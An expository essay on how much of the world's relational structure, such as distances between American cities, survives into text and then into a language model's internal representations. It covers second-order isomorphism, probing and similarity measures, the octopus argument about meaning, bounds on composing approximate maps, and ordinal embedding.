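# How much of the world's structure survives the passage through text into a language model

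## The two maps and what it means to preserve structure

A language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a passage. If it learns only from text, its only contact with cities, rivers or diseases is through what people have written about them. Information about the world reaches such a model in two steps. First, people describe things in text, and their descriptions keep some of the relations among those things and lose others. Training then turns the text into numerical states inside the model, and more is lost. Psychologists, computer scientists and philosophers ask how much of the world's pattern of relations survives both steps, and whether the surviving pattern can make a model's internal states represent the world and not only the text.

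### Four cities

Memphis and Nashville are about 315 km apart. Chicago is about 635 km from Nashville and 775 km from Memphis, and Seattle is about 2,800 to 3,200 km from each of the other three. The four cities and the six distances between them form a *relational structure*, which is a set of items and the relations among them. Other relations among the same cities, such as which is larger or further west, would give a different structure.

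People rarely write such distances down, but they mention places when they write about floods, ball games and court cases. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) tested whether geography gets into newspapers this way, because writers mention neighbouring places in similar contexts. They took 50 large American cities and samples from three newspapers of the mid-1990s. They used latent semantic analysis, which counts how often each word occurs in each paragraph and then compresses the table of counts. For the *New York Times*, the table had 53,263 words and 35,299 paragraphs, and the compression left 300 numbers for each word. Two city names end up with similar numbers if similar words surround them, even if the names never appear together. Counting how often two names share a paragraph would not have worked, since Memphis and Nashville might never do so in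 a sample of that size.

An algorithm then used the similarities between all pairs of names to place the 50 cities on a plane. The resulting map correlated with the real one at 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. Squaring these correlations shows that the text accounted for between 8 and 28 per cent of the variation in position. The maps are imprecise, but they came from articles that nobody wrote to describe geography. Part of the correlation could have come from a newspaper habit of opening stories with the city and then the state, which puts both Memphis and Nashville next to "Tennessee". Louwerse and Zwaan therefore also counted how often city names occurred within four or five words of each other in a trillion-word web corpus, and got a correlation of 0.32. This suggests that the newspaper format does not fully explain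 the result, though the cruder count needed about 250,000 times as much text.

The *world-to-text map* assigns written descriptions, and the statistics of those descriptions, to things in the world. The *text-to-model map* assigns internal states of a trained model to words and passages. Applying the first map and then the second gives the *composed map*, which goes, for example, from the city of Memphis to whatever internal states a model assigns to "Memphis".

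### Isomorphism, homomorphism and the second-order kind

A good road map preserves the distances among the four cities. Each city has its own dot, and one pair of cities is closer together than another exactly when its dots are. This is an *isomorphism*, a one-to-one map that preserves relations in both directions. For a relation $R$ among the cities and a matching relation $S$ among the dots, a map $f$ is an isomorphism if it pairs each city with its own dot, every dot is used, and $R(a,b)$ is true exactly when $S(f(a),f(b))$ is true.

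A *homomorphism* is less strict, since it only has to preserve relations in one direction and may merge distinct items. For example, the map from cities to their time zones sends Memphis, Nashville and Chicago to Central and Seattle to Pacific. If one of these cities is at least as far west as another, its zone is at least as far west as the other's. The converse is false, because Nashville's zone is at least as far west as Memphis's (they share a zone), but Nashville is east of Memphis.

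Neither term means anything until we specify which relations count. Isaac (2019) illustrates this with numbers in *The Allegory of Isomorphism*. The whole numbers and the fractions pair off one to one, so they match as bare collections. But no pairing can preserve their order, because there is always another fraction between any two fractions, while no whole number lies between 2 and 3. The newspaper map has a similar limit. Louwerse and Zwaan concede that their method cannot tell the real United States from a mirror image with east and west exchanged, so it can preserve distances among the cities without preserving compass directions.

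A list of 300 numbers does not resemble a city on the Mississippi. The psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman addressed this difficulty for mental images in *Second-Order Isomorphism of Internal Representations* (1970). They wrote that "the internal representation for a square need not itself be square", but that it should be more closely related to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash or the taste of a persimmon. A match between the relations among objects and the relations among their representations is called a *second-order isomorphism*. Every claim that a language model mirrors geography, colour or history is a claim that such a match exists.

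In practice the match is always approximate. The weakest match only keeps distinct things distinct. A better one also preserves each item's nearest neighbour, and a still better one preserves the rank order of all the distances. For a large set of points, that order is enough to recover the layout almost exactly, except for its size, its orientation and a possible mirror reversal. A stricter measure is *distortion*, the largest difference between a distance in the source and the matching distance in the image, after rescaling.

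### Distance inside a model

The 300 numbers for a word form a vector, which we can treat as a point in a space with 300 axes. Latent semantic analysis produces a *static word embedding*, a vector for each word that stays the same in every sentence. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how modern language models instead start with a generic vector for each piece of text and revise it layer by layer based on the surrounding words. The activity of a layer is also a point in a space, with one axis for each unit in the layer and often thousands of axes in total.

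Researchers usually measure nearness in such a space by the angle between two vectors and not by the straight line between their tips, because, as *The Geometry of Culture* (2018) notes, distance in high-dimensional spaces defies intuitions formed in two or three dimensions. The measure is the cosine,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Single coordinates matter little. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, list the operations that leave the geometry alone: one can rotate or reflect the whole cloud of points without changing any distance or angle, and one can enlarge it without changing any angle. Stretching it along one axis generally changes both. That last operation separates the two methods that researchers use most.

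A *probe* is a simple model, usually linear, that learns to predict a property from a network's internal activity. To probe for latitude, one collects the vectors $v_i$ for many places with known latitudes $y_i$ and looks for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_i (y_i - w\cdot v_i - b)^2 + \lambda\|w\|^2 .$$

The second term penalises large weights. Without it, a probe with thousands of numbers per place and only a few hundred places could reproduce any latitudes, even random ones. For the same reason, only the score on places left out of the fitting counts. That score is usually $R^2$, which is one minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average latitude. A perfect probe scores 1 and a useless one scores 0 or less. $R^2$ can make a probe look more accurate than it is, since at 0.75 the typical error is still half as large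 as that of guessing the average.

A high score can also come from coarse information. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) compares each probe with a baseline that assigns every place the average coordinates of its country. If the places left out of the fitting are in countries that were included in it, this baseline can score well even though it gives all towns in a country the same location.

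One can also estimate a coordinate from word vectors without fitting a probe. In *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations*, Gatti, Marelli and colleagues (2022) took the cosine between the name of each of 25 European capitals and the word "North", then subtracted the cosine between the name and "South". Across eight languages, real latitude accounted for 24 per cent of the variation in this "linguistic latitude", and real longitude accounted for 10 per cent of the variation in the equivalent east–west measure. The fit is weak, but the method can distinguish north from south, which the newspaper map could not.

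*Representational similarity analysis* needs no fitting either. Across all pairs of items, it correlates how dissimilar the two items are in the world with how dissimilar their vectors are, often by rank. The table shows this for the four cities. The distances are real, but the vector dissimilarities (one minus the cosine) are invented for illustration.

| Pair | Distance (km) | Rank | Invented dissimilarity | Rank |
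|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memphis–Nashville | 315 | 1 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Nashville–Chicago | 635 | 2 | 0.45 | 3 |
| Memphis–Chicago | 775 | 3 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Chicago–Seattle | 2,790 | 4 | 0.40 | 2 |
| Memphis–Seattle | 3,005 | 5 | 0.70 | 5 |
| Nashville–Seattle | 3,170 | 6 | 0.75 | 6 |

The invented vectors put Chicago and Seattle too close together, as might happen if business pages often discuss both. That error alone lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.83. How impressive 0.83 is depends on the number of cities. The pairs are not independent, since each city appears in three of them, so the usual check is to shuffle the names and count how often a random assignment gives a correlation at least as high. This check can prove very little with four cities, which allow only 24 assignments, but fifty cities give 1,225 pairs and a much harder test.

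The two methods can give different results for the same model. A probe may find latitude along one direction in a space with thousands of dimensions and ignore the rest. Representational similarity analysis, in its basic form, uses all directions together, so if most of the space represents size, industry or sport, geography may barely affect the correlation. A high probe score therefore doesn't show that the whole space is laid out like a map, and the model may still encode location when the similarity score is low.

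### What each map leaves out and gets wrong

Text never describes most things in the world, and it describes many others only a few times. The effect shows among the 50 cities in the *New York Times* sample, where the recovered positions correlated with the real ones at 0.24 for the 33 least mentioned cities and 0.59 for the seven most mentioned, though seven cities is a small sample for a correlation. The same description can also fit different things. "A few hours' drive" fits many distances, and "the South" includes both Memphis and Miami.

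The text-to-model map merges some things that the text keeps distinct. The Arlington on Louwerse and Zwaan's list is in Texas, but newspapers also write about the one in Virginia. Readers can generally tell from the article which one is meant, but a static embedding pools every use of the name into one vector. Barenholtz avoids this with a second kind of static vector, trained on Wikipedia links, which gives each article, and so each Arlington, its own vector. A language model that revises its vectors by context may also separate the two if the passage contains a clue.

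The composed map has the faults of both its parts, including noise. Writers make mistakes, and some of them lie or write fiction. *Reconstructing Maps from Text* cites earlier work that recovered maps from novels as well as from news, but a novel can describe a consistent geography for a country that does not exist, and the word counts don't show that it is invented. The vectors also depend partly on chance, since another sample from the same newspapers would have given somewhat different ones. The kind of text matters a great deal too. *Onomastics 2.0* (2013) compared the real distances between cities with the similarity of their names in co-occurrence networks. In the network built from Twitter messages, it found no significant correlation except in a narrow band of very high similarity scores.

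### Surviving structure and content

We can measure how much of the world's structure survives in a model's states, but even perfect preservation would not settle whether those states have *content* about the world. To have content about Memphis, a state must be able to be right or wrong about Memphis, but an arrangement of points can happen to match the map of Tennessee without being right or wrong about anything.

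The best-known argument for doubt is in *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020). They define meaning as the relation between a linguistic expression and what a speaker intends to convey with it, which is usually something outside language. In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns and learns to predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

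The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can reply with the sort of praise that B used to send, though it wouldn't recognize a coconut if it saw one. But when a bear attacks A and A asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, Bender and Koller argue that the octopus has nothing useful to say. It has learned the form of the messages, and in their view it can't learn how form relates to things from form alone, however much of it there is.

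The story combines a forecast about behaviour with a claim about meaning. Bender and Koller expected a system trained only on form to fail a sufficiently sensitive version of Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell machine from human by conversation. Millière and Buckner report that language models now reliably pass short controlled versions. The forecast therefore looks much weaker than it did in 2020, though it is not strictly refuted, because short tests may not be sensitive enough and current chatbots also learn from human ratings of their answers. The claim about meaning does not depend on the forecast, because an octopus that gave excellent advice about bears might still have no states that are about bears.

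Some philosophers reply that a word can refer through the chain of past uses that leads back to its object, and that a model may inherit this chain along with the word. Others hold that a concept's meaning comes from its role among other concepts, which text shows in abundance. A third reply is that if the telegraph traffic reflects how coconuts, ropes and palm trees are related on the island, the octopus's record of the traffic may come to have the same structure, and this shared structure might be what connects the octopus's states to the island. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, concludes that a structural match alone is not enough for this third reply to succeed.

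Structural matches are too easy to produce. Suppose we name four spoons after the four cities and define the "gap" between two spoons as the distance between their cities. The spoons are now isomorphic to the cities, but they represent nothing. The mathematician Max Newman raised a similar worry in 1928. Isaac thinks it misguided because it treats structure as if it were only a matter of the number of items. That reply works against the spoons, because we defined their "gap" to fit the cities. Nobody invented the cosine to fit American geography, and the names determine in advance which vector goes with which city. But a match can also hold between relations that nobody defined to fit. Williams imagines that distances among patterns of activity in a frog's brain correspond, by luck, to distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy, and the frog still has no thoughts about asteroids.

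Luck is a poor explanation for a match across 50 cities, let alone thousands of places. The text is a more plausible explanation. Word statistics match the world to some degree, as the newspaper map shows, so a model that had captured only those statistics would also match the world indirectly. Williams argues, for example, that the similarity between a model's vectors and the space of colours could be a side effect of how people use "turquoise" and "navy". If so, the model's states would be about the words, and their match with the colours would play no part in what the model does. Most philosophers who ground content in structure therefore require an *exploited correspondence*, a match that the system uses and that helps explain its success at a task.

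## How losses add up when approximate maps are composed

The world's structure reaches a model trained on text through two maps, one from the world to text and one from text to the model's vectors. Researchers often study the maps separately. For instance, they measure how well newspapers match geography, and then how well a model's vectors match the newspapers. Whether two good matches imply that the vectors match geography depends on how good the matches are and how they are measured, because losses combine differently for rankings, distances, correlations and information.

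### Exact maps compose without trouble

Suppose a relation $R$ among cities holds exactly when a relation $S$ holds among their descriptions, and $S$ holds exactly when a relation $T$ holds among a model's states. With $f$ for the world-to-text map and $g$ for the text-to-model map,

$$R(a,b)\iff S(f(a),f(b))\iff T(g(f(a)),g(f(b))).$$

If both maps also pair their items one to one, so does the composed map, which is then an isomorphism. A homomorphism only guarantees that relations in the source carry over to the target, not the reverse, but composing two homomorphisms still gives a homomorphism. For example, the map from cities to time zones preserves "at least as far west as", and so does a second map that sends the Eastern and Central zones to "east" and the Mountain and Pacific zones to "west". But each step may merge more items. New York and Nashville are in different zones, but the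 second map sends both to "east", and no later map can separate them.

This reasoning fails when the maps are only approximate. One distance can be indistinguishable from a second, and the second from a third, even though the first and third clearly differ. Likewise, a chain of nearly certain links can lead to an uncertain conclusion. This is one reason the philosopher Fred Dretske held that a signal carries information only if every link is certain.

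Gaps in coverage cause a separate problem. If newspapers mention 80 of 100 towns and a model has a usable vector for 90 per cent of those 80 names, 72 towns remain. But if the 90 per cent applies to all names in the newspapers, we can't tell how many towns remain. If there are 800 names, the 80 missing ones could be all the towns. This is an extreme case, but losses do tend to fall on particular items, as with the rarely mentioned cities that the newspaper map placed worst.

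### Order comparisons

Is Memphis closer to Nashville than to Chicago? A map preserves this comparison if the answer is the same on both sides. Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, score the match between two spaces by the share of such comparisons that agree. For distances $d_X$ in one space and $d_Y$ in the other, the score is

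$$\Pr\big[\operatorname{sign}(d_X(a,b)-d_X(a,c))=\operatorname{sign}(d_Y(a,b)-d_Y(a,c))\big]$$

for three items drawn at random. A second version of the score uses four items and compares the distance within one pair to the distance within another.

The invented vectors for the four cities put Chicago and Seattle too close together. They get 10 of the 12 three-city comparisons right, a score of 0.83. Both errors are in comparisons of distances from Chicago, where the vectors place Seattle nearer than both Nashville and Memphis. The same vectors get all three four-city comparisons right, so they score 1 on the second version.

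Now let the world-to-text map keep a share $p$ of the comparisons and the text-to-model map a share $q$. A comparison can come out wrong at the end only if at least one map reversed it. The share of errors is therefore at most $(1-p)+(1-q)$, so the composed map keeps at least

$$p+q-1.$$

More generally, Soares and colleagues prove that one minus their score obeys the triangle inequality (going from one space to another through a third is never shorter than going directly). So if two maps each keep 0.9 of the comparisons, their composition keeps at least 0.80.

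The worst case occurs when the two maps make their errors on different comparisons. If both reverse the same one, the second reversal undoes the first. When the errors are independent and there are no ties, a comparison survives if both maps keep it or both reverse it, so the composed share is

$$pq+(1-p)(1-q).$$

In the independent case, two maps at 0.9 give 0.82, which is hardly better than the worst case. Two maps at 0.7 give 0.58 in the independent case and 0.40 in the worst case. These scores are poor because unrelated spaces score about 0.5, not 0, so a guarantee of 0.40 doesn't ensure that any structure survives. Soares and colleagues show that this baseline holds for any number of items or dimensions. They suspect that scores far below it are rare in practice, though their analysis of such scores covers only points on a line.

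Under independence, the maps' advantages over chance multiply. If we rescale each share so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1, a map at 0.7 has an advantage of 0.4. Composing two such maps gives an advantage of $0.4\times0.4=0.16$, which corresponds to the 0.58 above.

### Distances

Rankings ignore how large an error is, but distortion records the largest one. Bogaty and Tuzhilin (2025), in *Fundamentals of Theory of Continuous Gromov–Hausdorff distance*, write it as

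$$\operatorname{dis} f=\sup_{x,x'}\big|\,d_X(x,x')-d_Y(f(x),f(x'))\,\big|,$$

and state the rule for composition:

$$\operatorname{dis}(g\circ f)\le \operatorname{dis} f+\operatorname{dis} g.$$

The distance between any two cities can change between the world and the text, and again between the text and the model. The total change from the real distance to the model's distance cannot exceed the sum of these two changes. All three distances must be in the same units, so one first has to convert word similarities and vector angles into kilometres.

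Suppose that after this conversion the text is wrong by at most 200 km on any pair of cities, and the model departs from the text by at most 150 km. The composed map is then wrong by at most 350 km. Memphis and Nashville, which are really 315 km apart, could end up anywhere from 0 to 665 km apart. But two real distances that differ by more than 700 km must keep their order, because each can change by at most 350 km. Among the four cities, each of the three distances that involve Seattle is at least 2,000 km longer than each of the other three. The bound therefore guarantees the order in 9 of the 15 comparisons between distances, so the coarse geography survives. The order among the three short distances, and among the three long ones, may or may not survive.

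Distortion measures only the largest error, so one misplaced city can determine it for the whole map. The share of preserved comparisons is much less sensitive. Soares and colleagues derive a bound for outliers, which implies that moving one city out of fifty changes their three-item score by at most 6 percentage points, because only 6 per cent of the triples include that city.

Mathematicians also compare spaces whose items have no names. A *correspondence* matches the items of two spaces so that every item has at least one partner, and the *Gromov–Hausdorff distance* is half the smallest distortion that any correspondence $R$ can achieve:

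$$d_{GH}(X,Y)=\tfrac12\inf_R \operatorname{dis} R.$$

This distance also obeys the triangle inequality. *Lectures on Hausdorff and Gromov-Hausdorff Distance Geometry* (2020) proves this by chaining two correspondences through the middle space. So if the world is close in shape to the text, and the text is close in shape to the model, the world is fairly close in shape to the model.

Two maps can be close in shape even when their points are labeled differently. Suppose a model's map of the four cities is perfect except that the vectors for "Memphis" and "Seattle" are swapped. The Gromov–Hausdorff distance to the real map is zero, because the points can be matched correctly if their names are ignored. If the names are kept, the model puts Memphis 3,170 km from Nashville, and the distortion is 2,855 km. Researchers who study language models nearly always keep the names, so the rule for $\operatorname{dis}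 f$ applies.

### Correlations

Most published comparisons report correlations, but two positive correlations in a chain do not guarantee a positive correlation between its ends. A Good Morning America column recounts an example that Langford, Schwertman and Owens published in 2001. Among regular batters for the New York Yankees, players with more triples tended to have more base hits, and players with more base hits tended to have more home runs, but triples and home runs were not positively correlated. *Correlation is Not (Always) Transitive*, a post on a personal blog, gives a numerical example in which the correlations between successive variables are 0.68 and 0.70, while the correlation between the first and last is −0.05.

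We can see how this can happen by treating correlations as angles. Fifty cities have 1,225 pairs, which gives three lists of 1,225 numbers: the real distances, the dissimilarities in the text and the dissimilarities in the model. If we subtract the average from each list and treat the result as a vector with 1,225 components, the correlation between two lists is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The same holds for rank correlations, the usual choice in representational similarity analysis, if we first replace the values with their ranks.

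Let the text correlate with the world at $r=\cos\alpha$ and the model with the text at $s=\cos\beta$. The angle between world and model can be at most $\alpha+\beta$, just as a traveller who turns by 30° and then by 40° is at most 70° off the original course. Taking the cosine gives a lower limit on the end-to-end correlation:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=rs-\sqrt{(1-r^2)(1-s^2)}.$$

A correlation of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of 45.6°. Two such angles add up to 91.1°, so the lowest possible correlation between the two ends of the chain is −0.02. If both links have a correlation of 0.9, each angle is 25.8° and the minimum is 0.62. For links with positive correlations $r$ and $s$, the minimum is above zero only when $r^2+s^2>1$, which means that the shares of variation the two links explain must add up to more than 100 per cent. The newspaper maps of Louwerse and Zwaan explained between 8 and 28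 per cent of the variation in the cities' positions. If the first link in a chain were that weak, the second would have to explain more than 92 per cent (if the first explained 8) or 72 per cent (if it explained 28) to guarantee a positive correlation between the two ends.

The LessWrong essay *when is correlation transitive* proves the same limit in a way that also gives the typical case. The proof splits the world's list into a part that the text predicts and a remainder that it does not, and then does the same for the model's list. If $c$ is the correlation between the two remainders, the end-to-end correlation is

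$$rs+c\sqrt{(1-r^2)(1-s^2)}.$$

The worst case is $c=-1$ and the best is $c=1$. If the remainders are unrelated, $c=0$ and the correlation is $rs$. The essay also shows that $rs$ is the average correlation over all arrangements of three random vectors with the given links. Even this average falls quickly, since two correlations of 0.3 give an average of 0.09.

The table gives the worst and middle cases for two equal links. Chance is about 0.5 for comparisons and 0 for correlations.

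| Each link | Comparisons kept, at worst | Comparisons kept, independent errors | Correlation, at worst | Correlation, unrelated remainders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.58 | −0.02 | 0.49 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

A correlation can vanish when maps are composed, even in ordinary cases. Suppose that newspapers treat two cities as similar partly because they are close together and partly because they have the same industries, and that these two influences are equally strong and unrelated. The text then correlates with geography at 0.71. A model that picked up only the industrial part would also correlate with the text at 0.71, but it would have no correlation with geography, because the two correlations come from different influences on the text.

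The remainders can also raise the model's correlation with the world. If the text correlates with the world at 0.5 and the model with the text at 0.9, the end-to-end correlation can be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.83. At the upper end, the model matches the world better than the text does. This is possible even for a model that learned only from text, because "the text" here means one measured statistic, such as how often city names occur together. The model may also learn from sentences that state distances or directions, which the statistic leaves out.

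All these limits apply only if the three lists describe the same items. *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies* (Safer and Watson, 2008) works out which pairs of correlations guarantee a chosen level for the third, and is intended for variables from different investigations. To guarantee a third correlation of at least 0.5, two equal correlations would each need to be at least 0.87. But if one team compares newspapers with the world for American cities, and another compares a model with newspapers for European cities, the two correlations guarantee nothing about the third, however high they are.

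### Similarity scores that add up

People often convert a similarity score into a dissimilarity by subtracting it from 1. If two links each have a similarity of 0.9, each dissimilarity is 0.1, but the dissimilarity between the two ends can be as large as 0.38. That is more than the sum of the two dissimilarities, 0.2, so this measure violates the triangle inequality and is not a true distance.

*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) looked for such violations in real data. It compared the activity of 48 regions of the mouse brain during a short film. Representational similarity analysis produced at least one violation for 14 of the 1,128 pairs of regions. A dissimilarity based on canonical correlation, which looks for matching weighted sums of units in two systems, produced violations for 17 pairs. Violations of the second measure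 were more common in a collection of artificial networks, where they affected 10,128 of 100,000 sampled pairs.

Their remedy is to report the angle and not its cosine. They centre each table of vectors, scale it to a total length of 1, and rotate or reflect one table until it fits the other as well as possible:

$$\theta(X,Y)=\min_{Q}\arccos\langle X,\,YQ\rangle .$$

Here $Q$ runs over all rotations and reflections. To see that these angles obey the triangle inequality, let $Q_1$ be the best alignment of the text $Y$ with the world $X$, and $Q_2$ the best alignment of the model $Z$ with the text. Performing $Q_2$ and then $Q_1$ aligns the model with the world. The resulting angle is at most the sum of the other two, because applying $Q_1$ to both text and model leaves the angle between them unchanged. The best alignment of the model with the world has an angle no larger than this. The argument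 fails if combining two permitted operations can give one that is not permitted, or if an operation changes distances. Williams and colleagues therefore require the operations to preserve distances and to form a *group*, meaning that combining two of them or reversing one always gives another permitted operation.

For representational similarity analysis, taking the arccosine of the correlation is enough to turn it into a distance. This provides no new guarantee, since two angles of 45.6° still add up to more than a right angle, but it shows how much could be lost. Linear regression scores are harder to fix. Williams and colleagues point out that $R^2$ depends on which system is used to predict the other, so it is not symmetric. The same is true of probe scores, which cannot be chained as if they were distances.

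### Causal relations

Texts also describe causes and effects, and the choice of measure matters there too. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, discuss a model of a room with two air conditioners that each affect the temperature. They simplify it twice, first deleting the influence of one machine and then that of the other. At each stage they compare the model's predictions for when someone sets both machines to their highest setting, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, an average of the logarithm of the ratio between two sets of probabilities.

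The first simplification has an error of 0.22 and the second an error of 0.39, but composing them gives an error of 1.52, more than twice their sum. The original model predicts a temperature above the lowest reading in 39 per cent of cases, and the final model does so in 0.01 per cent. Rischel and Weichwald prove that the error of the composition can be arbitrarily large, however small the two separate errors are.

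They avoid the problem by switching to the Jensen–Shannon distance. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two models produces a temperature reading. The distance is the square root of the average information the reading gives about the toss. By this measure the two errors are 0.20 and 0.22, and the combined error is 0.37, which is less than their sum of 0.42. The combined error is never more than the sum, because the distance obeys the triangle inequality and putting two sets of predictions through the same further step cannot make them easier to tell apart. Earlier work had shown that composing exact simplifications gives another exact simplification.

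Later papers reach similar results for related measures. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) proves that the total error along a chain is at most the sum of the errors at each step, if the interventions at the different levels are compatible. According to *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (2023), a second step may lower the total error. All three papers deal with explicit causal models with a fixed list of variables. Newspapers and language models do not come with such a list, so the theorems apply to the composed map only after someone specifies the variables at all three levels.

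### Information can survive when geometry does not

For information, the rule is an upper limit. Let $W$ be some fact about the world, $T$ the text and $M$ the model's state. The *mutual information* $I(W;T)$ is the number of bits by which reading the text reduces one's uncertainty about the fact. If the model's state depends on the fact only through the text, the *data processing inequality* says that

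$$I(W;M)\le I(W;T).$$

Suppose an article concerns one of the four cities, each equally likely, so that identifying the city takes 2 bits. If the article mentions only the time zone, a reader gains 0.81 bits on average. However long a model trains on that article, it can't learn from it whether "Central" meant Memphis, Nashville or Chicago, although it might learn this from other articles about the same event. The inequality doesn't apply to models that also learn from photographs, unless $T$ includes the photographs.

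The inequality limits how much information a model can hold about a fact but does not guarantee that it holds any. The second step loses at most $H(T\mid M)$ of the information about the fact, where $H(T\mid M)$ is the uncertainty about the text that remains once we know the model's state. This bound is weak because texts contain so much besides the fact. If an article contains 1,000 bits and a model keeps 990 of them, the missing 10 could include all the information about location.

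A map can preserve all the information about a structure and still distort its distances. Stretching a flat map of the four cities tenfold from north to south loses no information, because anyone who knows about the stretching can undo it, and a linear probe could still read off latitude and longitude. But Memphis is now about 7,500 km from Chicago, while Seattle, which was more than three times as far away as Memphis, is only about 6,900 km from it. The scores of Soares and colleagues would fall because Seattle is now nearer to Chicago than Memphis is. One similarity score can also miss what another detects. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) warns that a rise in one score does not imply that two geometries are converging in every respect, because each score compares only some of the relations.

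### What the bounds leave open about real text

Worst-case bounds assume that errors fall where they do the most harm, but real errors may not. Suppose a fifth of all distance comparisons are so close that each map decides them by a coin toss, while both maps get all the others right. Each map then preserves 0.9 of the comparisons, and so does the composed map, because the close comparisons still come out right half the time after a second coin toss. The worst case for the same two scores was 0.80. Whether newspapers and language models are closer to 0.9 or 0.80 depends on which comparisons each gets wrong, which $p$ and $q$ don't measure.

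The bounds also take the quality of the first map as given, although many people describe the same places, and their combined descriptions may be more accurate than any single one. Nor do the bounds account for how the maps came about, which can matter a great deal. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, study pairs of networks that solve the same task with as few units as possible. They prove that if the task is hard enough, a loose match in two successive layers, where one network's activity is a linear function of the other's plus a constant, forces a strict match between individual units. Between the two layers, each unit transforms its input nonlinearly, and a hard task makes the networks rely on many of these transformations. A linear match can then hold both before and after the nonlinear step only if the units correspond one to one. The theorem does not cover the world-to-text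 map, because a newspaper is not a network that solves its readers' task, but it shows that a weak match can imply a strong one when both systems are under the same pressure.

Similarity does not have to fall with every further step, because a later map can reverse an earlier map's errors, as in the order comparisons above. Still, it is reasonable to assume that it falls in a typical network. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) bases one of its six tests of similarity measures on this assumption, expecting neighbouring layers to be more alike than distant ones, and defends it as intuitive.

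Researchers can avoid most of these difficulties by comparing the model with the world directly. They can then use the bounds in the opposite direction, to find how much the model must differ from a given text statistic. Suppose a model's distances correlate with real ones at 0.9, while a word statistic correlates with them at 0.5. These correlations correspond to angles of 25.8° and 60°, so the model and the statistic must be at least 34.2° apart, and their correlation can be at most 0.83. The model's geometry is therefore not just a copy of that statistic. Either training has transformed the statistic into something more accurate, or the model has learned from parts of the text that the statistic ignores.

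## How many overlapping descriptions can restore lost structure

An article that describes Nashville as "a few hours' drive" from Memphis leaves out most of the information about the distance. Thousands of such articles can together preserve much more of it, because independent errors tend to cancel and because facts about one pair of cities constrain the distances between others. A corpus can therefore hold more of the world's structure than any single description in it, though how much more depends largely on which errors the writers share, since those don't cancel.

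### Averaging

Suppose that $n$ people estimate the distance from Memphis to Chicago. Each estimate is the true distance plus a *shared bias* $b$, an error that most describers make in the same direction, plus a personal error with a typical size of $s$. If the personal errors are independent and average out to zero, the typical error of the mean estimate is

$$\sqrt{b^2+\frac{s^2}{n}}.$$

With $s=200$ km and $b=20$ km, a single estimate is typically off by 201 km, the mean of 100 estimates by about 28 km, and the mean of 10,000 by about 20 km. The last 9,900 estimates reduce the error by only about 8 km more because the shared bias remains however many people take part.

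The number $n$ counts independent estimates, not texts. If a hundred newspapers copy their figures from five agency reports, $n$ is 5 and the typical error is 92 km.

Some shared biases preserve relational structure. If everyone overestimates every distance between cities by 10 per cent, the layout stays right and only the scale is wrong. A bias that lengthens only some distances, such as those across a national border, changes the layout, and adding more describers with the same bias won't correct it.

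### From order to distance

Writers seldom estimate distances in kilometres. They more often imply comparisons, for example that Memphis is closer to Nashville than to Chicago. *Revealing the Basis* (2018) notes that people often find relative similarity easier to report than explicit distances.

A majority vote can combine many people's comparisons. If each of 101 people independently gets a comparison right with probability 0.6, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. But if the probability is 0.4, because most people hold the same mistaken belief, the majority is right only about 2 per cent of the time.

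Correct comparisons of distances carry a lot of information about the distances themselves. Fifty cities on a plane have 100 coordinates, or 96 degrees of freedom if we ignore the map's position, orientation and size. The 1,225 distances between them give 749,700 comparisons between pairs of distances. Each comparison rules out some layouts, and together they leave little room to move the cities.

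Nonmetric multidimensional scaling uses this fact to look for a layout whose distances are in the given order. *Lens depth function and k-relative neighborhood graph* (2016) traces the method to papers by Shepard in 1962 and Joseph Kruskal in 1964. Shepard discussed an idealised case with a continuum of points. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling* (2026), rigorous proofs that the layout becomes unique as the number of points grows came much later.

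For points on a line, *Convergence rates for ordinal embedding* (2019) gives an explicit bound. Imagine a straight road 1,000 km long with a town at each end and others between them. Let $\alpha$ be the greatest distance from any spot on the road to the nearest town, as a share of the road's length. If a map gets every comparison among three towns right, we can shift, flip and rescale it so that every town is within

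$$2\alpha\left(\log_2\frac1\alpha+\frac32\right)$$

of its true position, again as a share of the road. With 51 evenly spaced towns, $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the error is below 163 km. With 501 towns it is below 23 km. The reason is that any town past the halfway point is closer to the far end, so a correct map must also put it past halfway. The same reasoning can then narrow down positions within each half.

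*Fast Stochastic Ordinal Embedding with Variance Reduction and Adaptive Step Size* (2019) points out that one can always move a finite set of points slightly without changing the order of their distances. It also notes that comparisons among $n$ items, even noisy ones, can fit perfectly in $n-2$ dimensions. A layout of 50 cities that gets every comparison right is therefore informative in two dimensions but not in 48, and a language model's vectors have far more than 48 dimensions.

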